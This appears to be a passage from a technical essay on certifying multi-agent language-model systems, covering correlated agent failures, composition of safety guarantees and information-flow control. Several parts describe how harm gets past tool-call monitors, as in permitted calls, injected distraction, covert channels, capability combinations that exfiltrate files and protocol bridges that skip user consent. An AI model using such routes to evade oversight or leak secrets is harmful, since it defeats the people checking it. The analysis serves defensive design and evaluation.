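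Budgets are an easier case. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) let an agent delegate work as long as the budgets it hands out fit within its own, and they found no breaches in their multi-agent tests. They cite a company whose research agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. A shared limit would have stopped them sooner. But the number of tokens (units of text) that a model processes in a call is known only afterwards, so a call already in progress can still exceed the budget.

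### Harm through permitted calls and plain text

A monitor that checks tool calls cannot stop harm that requires no forbidden call. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others put the attacker's content into the agent's reply to the user. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call using only values that were legitimate for the task. A series of permitted calls can also cause harm even if each call is harmless on its own.

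Information leaks are especially hard to catch. Suppose the agent has read a client's medical file and books one permitted hotel if the client is ill and another if not. Both bookings satisfy every clause, but anyone who knows the code and sees the booking learns whether the client is ill. The choice leaks information because it depends on the file. Detecting that dependence would require comparing this session with the one that a different file would have produced, and a monitor observes only one session.

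The best reply is to route more of the agent's actions and data access through the interface. In the travel contract, sending a message is itself a tool call, so a clause can restrict who receives it. The agent can also have the Airlock send the passport without seeing its contents, so it cannot paraphrase or encode them. Hiding the contents works well for a secret that the agent can handle without reading, but it doesn't help with the medical file if the agent needs the diagnosis to plan the trip.

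Xiao and colleagues recommend a separate content check for harm that depends on what a text means. Ciliberto and colleagues would let the parties name an expert in the contract, such as the model that rates hotels. The parties can then prove that the agent follows the expert's verdict, but not that the verdict is right. For example, a hotel could write its description to earn a high score. This moves the decision from one learned component to another, but the second has a much narrower task, and the parties can test it before they sign.

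The contract also leaves the agency's conflict of interest in place. It kept the agent from booking the Belvedere, which scored 5. But if the Belvedere had scored 7 and a better hotel at the same price had scored 9, the agent could have booked the Belvedere every night and collected the commission, with a valid proof for every call.

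## Pipelines of language models: when components fail together

A monitor can block a refund above the limit, but it cannot ensure that the agent works out the right refund. Tests can only show how often the agent gets it right. A guarantee about such work is therefore a probability, for example that the agent satisfies its contract in at least 90% of missions. When several agents work together, the usual way to combine these probabilities is to multiply them.

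### Two agents that are each 90% reliable

Agents A and B each fail in 10% of missions. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of missions. Without independence, the figure can be anything from 0 to 10%:

| How the failures overlap | Both fail | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| As often as chance predicts | 1% | 81% | 99% |
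| Always | 10% | 90% | 90% |

If p and q are two agents' success rates and c is the covariance of their successes, both succeed with probability pq + c and both fail with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) + c. When the agents tend to fail together, c is positive, so the products pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) underestimate these probabilities.

Whether this matters depends on what agent B is for. If the job needs both agents to succeed, the product of 81% is a conservative estimate of the success rate. If B is there to catch A's mistakes, the system fails when both fail, and the true failure rate can be ten times the 1% given by multiplying their failure rates.

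Neither agent's interface specifies how often the two agents fail together. If an operator replaces B with another agent that is also 90% reliable, the new agent satisfies the same contract, but the joint failure rate could rise from 1% to 10%. Such a replacement preserves every system guarantee derived from ordinary contracts, but when the contracts are probabilistic, it preserves only the guarantees that hold however much the agents' failures overlap.

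### The assumption behind the product

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* defines a probabilistic contract with three numbers, p, δ and k. With probability at least p, the agent must meet all its hard requirements throughout a session. Also with probability at least p, it must recover within k steps whenever it misses its soft requirements by more than a tolerance δ. For two agents in sequence, A and then B, the paper multiplies their probabilities and the probability that the handoff between them is valid. This requires that, given a valid handoff, B's chance of success does not depend on whether A satisfied its contract. The paper states this condition but does not test it.

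An earlier framework, *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), avoids one form of the problem by not combining contracts that share a random signal. This restriction does not help with two copies of a language model, because the weights they share do not appear at any interface.

Without any assumption about dependence, the best guarantee that all m agents succeed is

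max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)),

which is 100% minus the sum of the failure rates. ScenicProver uses the same rule to combine contracts. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the product is about 32%, but this floor is zero. Zero is a real possibility, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the missions.

In longer pipelines, the product of the components' success rates can overstate the pipeline's success rate even when every pair of components is positively dependent. Suppose three agents each succeed in 60% of missions, and every pair succeeds together in 38%, slightly more than the 36% expected by chance. All three might succeed in only 16% of missions, although the product is 21.6%. This happens if exactly two succeed in 66% of missions and none in the remaining 18%.

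### 18,000 missions

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the independence condition that the original framework assumed. They fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance, then ran 18,000 missions in which agent A passed its work to agent B. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code, not a language model, scored every result.

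Agent A was always Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Agent B was a second copy of it, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from another vendor, with 6,000 missions for each:

| Agent B | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
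| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

With two copies of one model, both succeeded in 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying their individual success rates gives 38.1%. Multiplying the individual rates therefore underestimated both joint success and joint failure, as the formula implies.

The last column is misleading as a comparison between vendors. Ministral, which comes from a different vendor than A, overlaps more with A than Gemma, which comes from the same vendor, but Ministral is also a weaker model and failed alone in 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma. Bhardwaj and colleagues rely mainly on the odds ratio, which is less affected by differences in failure rates. The odds that A's copy failed were about 11.5 to 1 when A failed and about 1 to 69 when A succeeded, which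 gives an odds ratio of nearly 800. Independent failures would give a ratio of 1. The ratio falls to about 130 with Ministral and 107 with Gemma.

Part of the association could arise because B received A's faulty work. To check this, the researchers ran two smaller sets of missions in which the agents worked separately. In one of them, the overlap was still 83% for two copies of the same model and 64% for Mistral Small and Gemma. Using a different model reduced the association in all six comparisons across the three layouts. One layout also included a pair of Mistral Small agents that never changed, and that pair's association did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons. It is therefore unlikely that some other difference between the runs caused the reduction.

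Changing the vendor as well as the model made no consistent difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who had predicted a further reduction, report this as a null result. This is weak evidence that vendors don't matter, because the experiment used only one replacement model from each vendor. The odds ratio was also lower for Gemma than for Ministral in all three layouts, and the difference was significant in one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found slightly higher correlations between the errors of models from the same vendor (0.53 compared with 0.46 on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 compared with 0.38 on a harder set). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlations between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models.

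Hard tasks, rather than shared weights, might account for much of the overlap in the main result, since Bhardwaj and colleagues do not break down their results by type of task. Suppose every model fails 95% of the time on one kind of mission, which makes up 40% of the total, and only 2% of the time on the rest. Even if failures are independent within each kind, each agent fails in 39.2% of missions and both fail in 36.1%, very close to the figures for two copies of Mistral Small. Multiplying the overall failure rates would be wrong under either explanation. An operator can certify each kind of task separately if hard tasks are the cause, but needs a different model if the cause is shared weaknesses.

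The models in the main experiment were also mid-sized and failed often. In a smaller test with the stronger Grok 4.5 as agent A, A failed in only 33 of 1,901 missions, but agent B failed in all 33 too. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data, although the measure they had registered beforehand supports the same conclusion about copies of one model. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that develops the certification software.

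### What redundancy still buys

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

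Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which separate programmers can misread in the same way. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios had no failures.

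Voting among programs written by language models helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) measured this on 224 programming problems. Votes among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement expected under independence, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Language models that judge other models' answers have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

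Even a small correlation between agents' errors can make a very low error target unreachable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a vote among eleven agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, aims for 3.4 errors per million, and describes a correlation of 0.99 as tolerable. Under the paper's own formula, a correlation of ρ contributes ρ × 5% to the error rate. A correlation of 0.99 would contribute almost 5%, making the vote hardly better than one agent, and even a correlation of 0.001 would contribute 50 errors per million.

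Even when two models never fail together, the result can be hard to interpret. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), two different models had to return hazard codes for seven chemical substances. If their failures had been independent, about three joint failures would have been expected, but none occurred. However, all of one model's failures involved a single substance, and the other's involved three, so the chance of no overlap was 4/7 however many times each model ran. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes correlated failures among agents built on one model as a risk, but notes that evidence from deployed systems remains limited.

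### A floor from measured joint successes

Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often groups of agents succeed together, rather than assuming independence, and calculate the worst case that fits the measurements. If agents A, B and C each succeed in 60% of missions and every pair succeeds together in 46.5%, then A succeeds while B fails in 13.5% of missions, and A succeeds while C fails in 13.5%. At worst, these two sets of missions don't overlap, so all three agents succeed in at least 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33% of missions. They succeed together in at most 46.5%, because all three can't succeed together more often than any pair does.

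With more agents, a linear program does the same calculation. Four agents have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program searches every assignment of probabilities to these patterns that agrees with the measured rates, and finds the lowest probability that all four succeed. Each measured rate is uncertain, so it enters as a confidence interval, and the intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true rates. If they do, the true probabilities are among those the program considers, so the minimum cannot be above the true success rate. This bound holds however the agents' failures are related, but it assumes that the missions are independent draws from one fixed mix.

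Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions, where all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. The program certified a lower bound of 24.55% on that rate using the success rates of single agents and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. If all these rates were known exactly, they would confine the four-copy rate to between 52.7% and 53.4%, so nearly all the remaining gap between the bound and the observed rate comes from the limited number of missions.

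But all four agents had worked on every mission, so the operator could count the missions where all four succeeded and certify about 50%, rather than the linear program's 41%. The program is useful when engineers have tested groups of components together but never the whole pipeline. It suits only small systems, because each additional agent doubles the number of patterns. The certificate also covers only the mission mix, model versions and layout that produced the data, so a model upgrade invalidates it.

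### Why more data can make a certificate worse

The analyst can also fit a statistical model of the dependence between agents' failures. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, gives each agent a hidden score on every mission. The score combines a part shared by all agents with a part specific to that agent, and the agent fails if its score is below its threshold. The analyst sets each threshold to match the agent's success rate, and sets the weight of the shared part to match how often pairs of agents fail together.

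For the three agents in the earlier example, this model predicts that all three succeed in 39.2% of missions. The true figure could be as low as 33%, and no amount of data on single agents and pairs would reveal the difference. With few missions, the analyst's lower confidence bound is well below 39.2% and may also be below 33%. With more data, the bound rises towards 39.2% and is eventually almost always above the true figure.

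Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this case with a bound meant to hold 95% of the time. It held in 36% of runs with 250 missions and in 1% of runs with 2,000. When the simulated agents followed the Gaussian model, the bound held in 94% to 96% of runs. The linear program's floor held in every run of both simulations.

The simulation deliberately used the worst case that fits the pairs, so it does not show how wrong models fitted to pairs are in practice. Chen's results give some idea. All 67 language models he tested were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are not many, but underestimating shared failures is dangerous for anyone who relies on one model to correct another. No vote among the 67 models' answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the 330 problems.

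### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Multiplication is valid without independence if each factor is the right conditional probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build a proposal on this fact. Their example is a care-home robot with a language model that plans visits to three residents. Three layers of checks apply in turn:

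- **User layer:** before the robot observes anything, this layer checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules.
- **Operational layer:** using sensor data, this layer checks that conditions are within those the robot is certified for. It blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way.
- **Functional layer:** while the robot moves, this layer limits its speed and force and stops it if somebody steps into its path.

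Bensalem and colleagues argue that safety needs at least three separate checks, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. Each layer has a probabilistic contract, and its guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F are the events that the three guarantees hold, then

P(all hold) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O).

With the illustrative figures from Bensalem and colleagues, the probability that all three layers succeed is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. The layers' overall success rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which would give 0.787 if the layers were independent and at least 0.770 if they were not. The 0.857 is higher because Bensalem and colleagues assume that the later layers do better on plans that are already sound. They ran no experiments to test this assumption.

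Another of their bounds adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to the floor of 0.770, giving 0.830. They call this a lower bound, but the addition overcounts runs in which all three layers fail, and their own exact calculation from the same figures gives a lower value, 0.826. That value also differs from 0.857 because the illustrative figures are inconsistent. The exact calculation assumes that the user and operational layers fail together in 2% of runs, whereas the conditional probabilities imply 4.3%.

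Using the product requires measuring the operational layer's success rate in runs where the user layer's guarantee actually held. Runs that the user layer approved are not a substitute, because that layer sometimes approves a bad plan. Suppose evaluators check 1,000 complete runs and find that the user guarantee held in 950, the operational guarantee also held in 893 of those, and all three guarantees held in 857. The product is then 950/1,000 × 893/950 × 857/893 = 857/1,000, the same as the direct count. Splitting the rate into factors shows which layer needs work but does not strengthen the certificate.

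Testing each layer separately would save effort, but the tests are valid only if their cases resemble what the earlier layers pass on. If a new language model writes different plans, all three factors may change, even if the software in the later layers stays the same. Steps within a run also influence one another, so evaluators cannot treat them as independent tests.

All three guarantees must hold in this design, so for given success rates, shared failures do not push the system's success rate below the floor of 0.770. But an operator may also expect the functional layer to prevent harm when the operational layer wrongly lets the robot proceed. The operator then needs to know how often the functional layer works in runs where the operational layer has failed, and the figure of 0.96 does not include those runs. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a separate physical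 model of the robot, so that an error in the language model is less likely to disable both.

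## Harmless components that combine into a harmful system

A system can cause harm even when every component works as intended, as when certified learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma all end up defecting. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) argues that, for AI agents in general, checking each component separately gives no formal guarantee about the combined system, however good the components are. If that were true without qualification, nobody could derive a safety property for a team of agents from guarantees about its members.

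### Capabilities that are dangerous together

Spera describes each agent by the capabilities it has. A rule adds new capabilities only if all the capabilities it requires are present. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything an agent with that set can eventually reach. It can be calculated by starting with the set and applying the rules until they add nothing new. An agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

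The proof needs only three capabilities. For example, let u₁ be reading private files, u₂ contacting outside servers, and f sending private files to an outsider, which is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together lead to f. For two agents with one capability each,

cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂},

because the rule never fires. Both agents are safe. If they pool their capabilities, the rule fires in the first round:

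cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Two harmless agents cannot form a harmful pair if every rule requires only one capability. Anything the pair could reach would then trace back to a single capability, and the agent that had it could have reached the same result alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians know the same effect from rules with several premises, and security researchers have studied attacks that combine permissions for decades. Only the application to AI agents is new.

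Some of the paper's other theorems do not hold up. One states that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But in the example above, u₂ adds one capability to an empty set and two to a set that already contains u₁. According to another, it is coNP-complete to recognize a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one capability. Such a problem probably has no fast solution. But a set of ten capabilities can be checked with eleven closure calculations, each of them fast, so the theorem can be true only if P equals NP.

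### How common joint dependencies are

Spera also examined 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed several capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other.

These figures do not measure danger, because a joint dependency can be ordinary. In Spera's travel example, an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. Spera did not count how many dependencies led to something forbidden, or how many arose between agents that had each passed a separate safety check. In the first benchmark, a program inferred the dependencies from the records, and two people checked a tenth of them. Spera plans to repeat the count on two more benchmarks that have independent information about dependencies.

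### Adding a composition condition

The three-capability example shows that a system can cause a bad outcome even when no component can cause it alone, so checking each component separately is not enough to certify the system. The amplifier loop shows the same for stability, since each amplifier is stable by itself but the loop is not. Contracts avoid this mistake in both examples. "This agent cannot reach f alone" is too weak a guarantee to imply anything about the pair, so the composition condition fails and the pair is not certified.

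One remedy is to use each agent's list of capabilities as its guarantee. The certifier pools the lists and computes a single closure, which is quick and doesn't require looking inside any agent. Spera proves an equivalent test for teams of any size. But somebody must first write down every dangerous combination, and a missing rule can make an unsafe team look safe.

The other remedy is to keep the capabilities apart. If each agent guarantees never to pass on its capability, neither ever has both, so the system cannot reach f. One strong guarantee is also enough. If no information from the private files ever leaves the first agent by any route, it doesn't matter whether the second agent shares its access to outside servers.

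### Secrecy compares several runs

That stronger guarantee differs in kind from most contracts. A monitor can enforce an ordinary safety property such as "the agent never contacts an outside server after reading a private file." Checking that the agent's messages reveal nothing about the files requires comparing runs, as with the agent that could reveal a client's medical file through its choice of hotel, so this guarantee is not an ordinary safety property.

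*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such requirements. A contract's guarantee is a set of permitted runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, with each system defined as the set of all its possible runs. Whether one run is acceptable can therefore depend on which other runs were possible.

The substitution rule that makes contracts convenient for retrained networks may not preserve secrecy. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, and nobody can predict which. An outsider who sees a 1 cannot deduce h, since the system could have output 1 whatever h was. A replacement that always outputs h reveals the secret every time. It still satisfies every assume-guarantee contract that the original satisfied, because each of its runs was also a possible run of the original.

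Some secrecy requirements do survive this kind of replacement. One requires a system to look deterministic to outsiders, so that what they see depends only on what they already know. Two runs are enough to expose a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that engineers can verify such a requirement as an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. The engineers give the copies different secrets and show that their public outputs never differ.

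Combining components can also destroy secrecy. Suppose one component outputs a random bit r, and another outputs 0 if r equals a secret bit h and 1 otherwise. Each output alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but together they reveal h.

In that example, an outsider has to combine the outputs. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) analyses an example by McCullough in which a feedback loop creates the leak. Two components process secret requests. When an outsider sends a cancel command, a component with no request in progress reports "nothing to cancel" half the time, and a busy component never does. If each component finishes its requests fast enough to be idle whenever the command arrives, its reports reveal nothing about secret activity.

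Now let each component send its finished requests to the other. A request then never leaves the loop, and one of the two components is always busy with it. If either is equally likely to be the busy one, the outsider sees the following reports:

| Secret activity | Neither reports | Only the first reports | Only the second reports | Both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
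| Constant | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

If both components report "nothing to cancel", the outsider knows there was no secret activity. A malicious program inside the system could use this to send messages out by starting or blocking requests. McLean gives the capacity of this channel as about 0.17 bits per command, although his figures give 0.16.

McLean finds that the secrecy properties he studies generally survive when components run side by side or when one feeds the next, but that only some survive when there is feedback. The strictest of them, Separability, survives all three. It requires that every possible public history can occur with every possible secret history. Public events therefore cannot influence secret ones, so the system could not, for example, send a log of public activity over a secret channel. As with gain, engineers can have a guarantee that composes if they accept one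 that excludes some harmless designs.

### Keeping secrets when agents write free text

A filter that searches messages for secret text cannot enforce secrecy between language-model agents, because an agent can paraphrase or encode what it knows. Information-flow control instead labels every piece of data, for example as "public" or "secret", and doesn't interpret the text. Once an agent has read something secret, everything it writes afterwards is also labelled secret, and a monitor outside the model blocks it from reaching public recipients. An agent that has read a medical file therefore can't leak its contents through its choice of hotel, because the monitor blocks the booking whichever hotel it chooses.

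*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, for programs that call a language model, changing the secret data does not change the probabilities of the public outputs, except possibly by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof treats the model as an unknown source of random text.

Enforcement is possible, but it can make agents much less useful. For example, a client may still want an agent to book a hotel after it has read the medical file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a model's context can combine information from many sources, which makes it hard to tell what a given output depends on. The cautious approach is to assume it depends on everything in the context. *APPA* (2026) describes how agents get stranded as a result, because their labels can only become stricter. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that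 agents lose more usefulness when a task needs more tool calls. Densely connected teams of agents lose less, but they probably also have more links to monitor.

Some designs reduce the loss by keeping the secret away from the model that makes the plans. In the systems that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds on, the planning model handles restricted data only as named variables, and an isolated model reads the contents. *APPA* lets an agent start a temporary copy of itself, which reads the data and returns an answer in a restricted format, while the original agent keeps its old label. Even answers in a restricted format can carry information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one record among a million, so somebody still has to set a limit on the number of answers.

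Agents could instead judge for themselves which questions are safe to answer. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, using 119 invented scenarios. Each agent held one table, such as one linking customer numbers to names or one linking customer numbers to purchases. An attacker could combine harmless-looking answers to learn that a named customer was monitoring himself for a possible heart problem.

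With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the three models tested blocked less than 40% of sensitive queries. When each agent also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted, the agents blocked 89% to 97%, but only 53% to 62% of legitimate tasks succeeded, compared with 64% to 76% under ordinary reasoning. Agents that shared their records of the questioner's queries and could each veto an answer achieved the best balance, blocking 86% to 90% of sensitive queries while 66% to 70% of legitimate tasks succeeded. Sharing records helps because no single agent can see what the questioner has already learned from the others. But this is not a guarantee, since at least a tenth of the sensitive queries still got through. Patil and colleagues did give the attacker an unusual advantage by supplying a correct plan for combining the answers.

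*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, finds that controls on individual steps address this kind of leak less than any other.

### Add-ons that are safe separately

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that complex systems often fail because independently safe features conflict. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts among skills, add-ons that users download to extend an agent. They examined 1,520 skills from a public registry and found 651 that had no forbidden combination of capabilities on their own. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22.25% had a forbidden combination when the two were put together, most often the ability to read files and to send data over the network.

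The true rate is much lower. A program assigned capabilities to the skills by searching them for certain words and code patterns. After a person audited 200 of the flagged combinations, Wang and colleagues estimated that only 18.2% were real risks. On that estimate, no more than about 7% of the pairs are risky.

A dangerous capability also does harm only if the model uses it. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly to download a program and run it, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands in all nine trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. They then gave the same request to six models from other companies and varied the installed skills. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a dangerous pair of skills and in 17 of 18 with no skills, so the dangerous pair did not make them more likely to comply. But these six models had no working tools and the test recorded only what they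 wrote, so it doesn't show how much harm an operator could prevent by removing a capability.

### Updates that interact

Some agents run on software that improves itself by changing the model's stored memories, instructions and tools with experience, while the model stays the same. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how harmless changes can combine to cause harm. One update adds Bob to a group whose members can see the stored bank accounts. Another stores a new account that Bob should not see. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to that account. A contract could prevent this by requiring every group member to be authorized to see every stored account, with both updates checked against that rule.

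In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues considered only pairs of updates where each update alone left the agent safe and able to do its task. No attacker had designed any of the updates. Each test combined a pair with one user request:

| Benchmark | Tests | Unsafe only with both updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

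The rates depend heavily on how each benchmark pairs updates with tasks, so they are not estimates for agents in general. Checking every pair of updates would also miss some violations. On two of the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found 18 sets of three updates that caused a violation even though every pair within each set was safe.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. With ten versions each of the memory, the instructions and the tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions of two or three of them, and one new version adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a record of which updates have interacted or plausibly could. Their monitor checks an action only when all the updates in a recorded interaction are in use. It cut failures with pairs of updates from 43 to three and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action left one failure but added 80 to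 140 seconds. The monitor can miss unrecorded interactions, and it relies partly on a language model to judge which interactions are plausible.

### Protocols joined by a bridge

Agents made by different companies use shared protocols to call tools and delegate work, and bridging software passes requests from one protocol to another. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) built formal models of five such protocol combinations, checked 21 security requirements across them, and found 20 violated. They report that none of these violations could have been detected by analysing one protocol alone.

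One of the failures bypasses the user's consent. Suppose one protocol requires the user to approve every payment and another has no approval step. If a bridge connects them, an agent can send a payment through the second protocol without asking the user. The first protocol still works as designed, but it guarantees approval only for payments that pass through it.

The five protocols in the study already had 33 violations when checked separately against 11 security principles, so the figure of 20 out of 21 does not show that sound protocols nearly always combine badly. Some of the joint failures start from one of these violations, such as not checking a tool's output for hidden instructions. The models also have only two or three agents, and Zheng and Zhang have not yet published tests of the combined protocols on real software. Bypassed consent is the clearest case of a new failure, and its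 composition condition is simply that the bridge must ask for approval whenever either protocol would.

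## Certifying an open-ended policy from tests

Any argument that a team of agents is safe starts from a guarantee about each agent, for example that it never passes on what it has read. If a monitor can enforce the guarantee at the agent's tool calls, nobody needs to know how the agent would behave without the monitor. If not, a company that rents a general-purpose language model over the internet has to infer the guarantee from the model's observed behavior.

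### From samples to every input

Observation is enough to certify some physical components. Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, consider a building with any number of rooms, each with its own cooler. Without knowing the equations that govern a room or which rooms affect one another, they certify that no room will reach 12 degrees if every room starts between 10 and 11.

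They look for a function B of a room's temperature that plays the part of a storage function. In this example it meets three conditions:

1. B is at most 150 at every starting temperature.
2. B is at least 200 at every temperature from 12 degrees up.
3. One time step later, B is at most a tenth of its current value plus 116.2.

If B starts at or below 150, it is at most 15 + 116.2 = 131.2 after one step, and by the same calculation it stays below 150 from then on. The room therefore never reaches 12 degrees.

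Zaker and colleagues can check the third condition only on samples. They collected 12,000, each recording a room's temperature, the influence of its neighbours and the room's temperature one step later. Every possible combination of temperature and influence lies within 0.0071 of a sampled one. To cover the gaps, they need a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how steeply the quantity they are checking can change. If a condition holds at every sample with a margin m, and every point is within d of a sample, then the condition holds everywhere with a margin of at least m − Ld.

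For the first two conditions, the smallest sampled margin is 11.39 and the slope is at most 116.3, so a margin of 11.39 − 116.3 × 0.0071, or about 10.6, remains at every temperature. These conditions involve only B, a formula the researchers chose, so anyone can confirm the slope with calculus. The third condition depends on how the room behaves. Its sampled margin is at least 21.3 and its estimated slope is 55.5, which leaves a margin of about 20.9.

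The result covers every temperature, with no probability of error. Lavaei and Angeli (2025) use the same argument in *From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks* to certify stability with "a guaranteed confidence of 1". In their systems, doubling every state and input also doubles the next state, so samples at distance 1 from the resting point determine the behaviour at every other distance.

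This confidence depends on the slope bound being correct. Where the equations are unknown, both papers estimate the slope by measuring it between many pairs of nearby samples and extrapolating from the steepest. The estimate is certain to be right only with unlimited data, and Zaker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume it is accurate. This assumption hardly matters for the rooms, since the proof would hold for any slope up to about 3,000, more than 50 times the estimate. For the proof to fail, a room would have to behave completely differently after a change of a hundredth of a degree, which anyone who knows how rooms warm up can rule out.

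The number of samples is a more practical limit. A grid with ten points along each axis needs 100 samples for two quantities and ten billion for ten. Certifying each room separately keeps the number manageable, because it then grows exponentially only with the number of quantities that describe one room.

### What a language model lacks

The argument requires a distance between inputs, and text has no natural one. "Refund $30" and "Refund $300" differ by one character, while two requests with the same meaning may not share a single word. A tester could count the edits that separate two texts, but one edit can turn an acceptable response into a forbidden one, so passing a test on one input implies nothing about even the most similar untested input. The tester could instead use another neural network to convert the texts into lists of numbers and measure the distance between those, but would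 still need to know how quickly the model's behaviour can change over that distance.

Nobody has such a bound for a general-purpose model. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, note that these models lack the boundedness and Lipschitz continuity that analyses of other learned controllers rely on. Access to the weights would not solve the problem, because exact methods for verifying neural networks do not scale to models of this size. The microgrid's designers built a gain bound into the architecture, but the makers of general-purpose models do not.

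An open-ended policy has no fixed list of test inputs to sample from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible messages of 1,000 tokens, far too many for any set of tests to cover. An agent also reads web pages and messages from other agents that were written after the tests. And because a model picks its words partly at random, it may respond badly to an input it handled well in a test.

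### What 3,000 clean runs show

Without a slope bound, the tester must rely on statistics. If a component fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million runs.

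In general, n clean runs support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million clean runs. One failure among the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 prompts consist of 30 scenarios, each written 100 times with different names or dates, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario. The tester then has 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%.

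Selective reporting weakens the bound too. A component that fails 0.1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, but if its developer repeats the 3,000-run test 14 times under slightly different conditions, there is about an even chance that at least one attempt will have no failures. Readers of a published score need to know how many runs and attempts produced it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not even give the number of test items in its internal benchmark for hallucination, the confident invention of facts.

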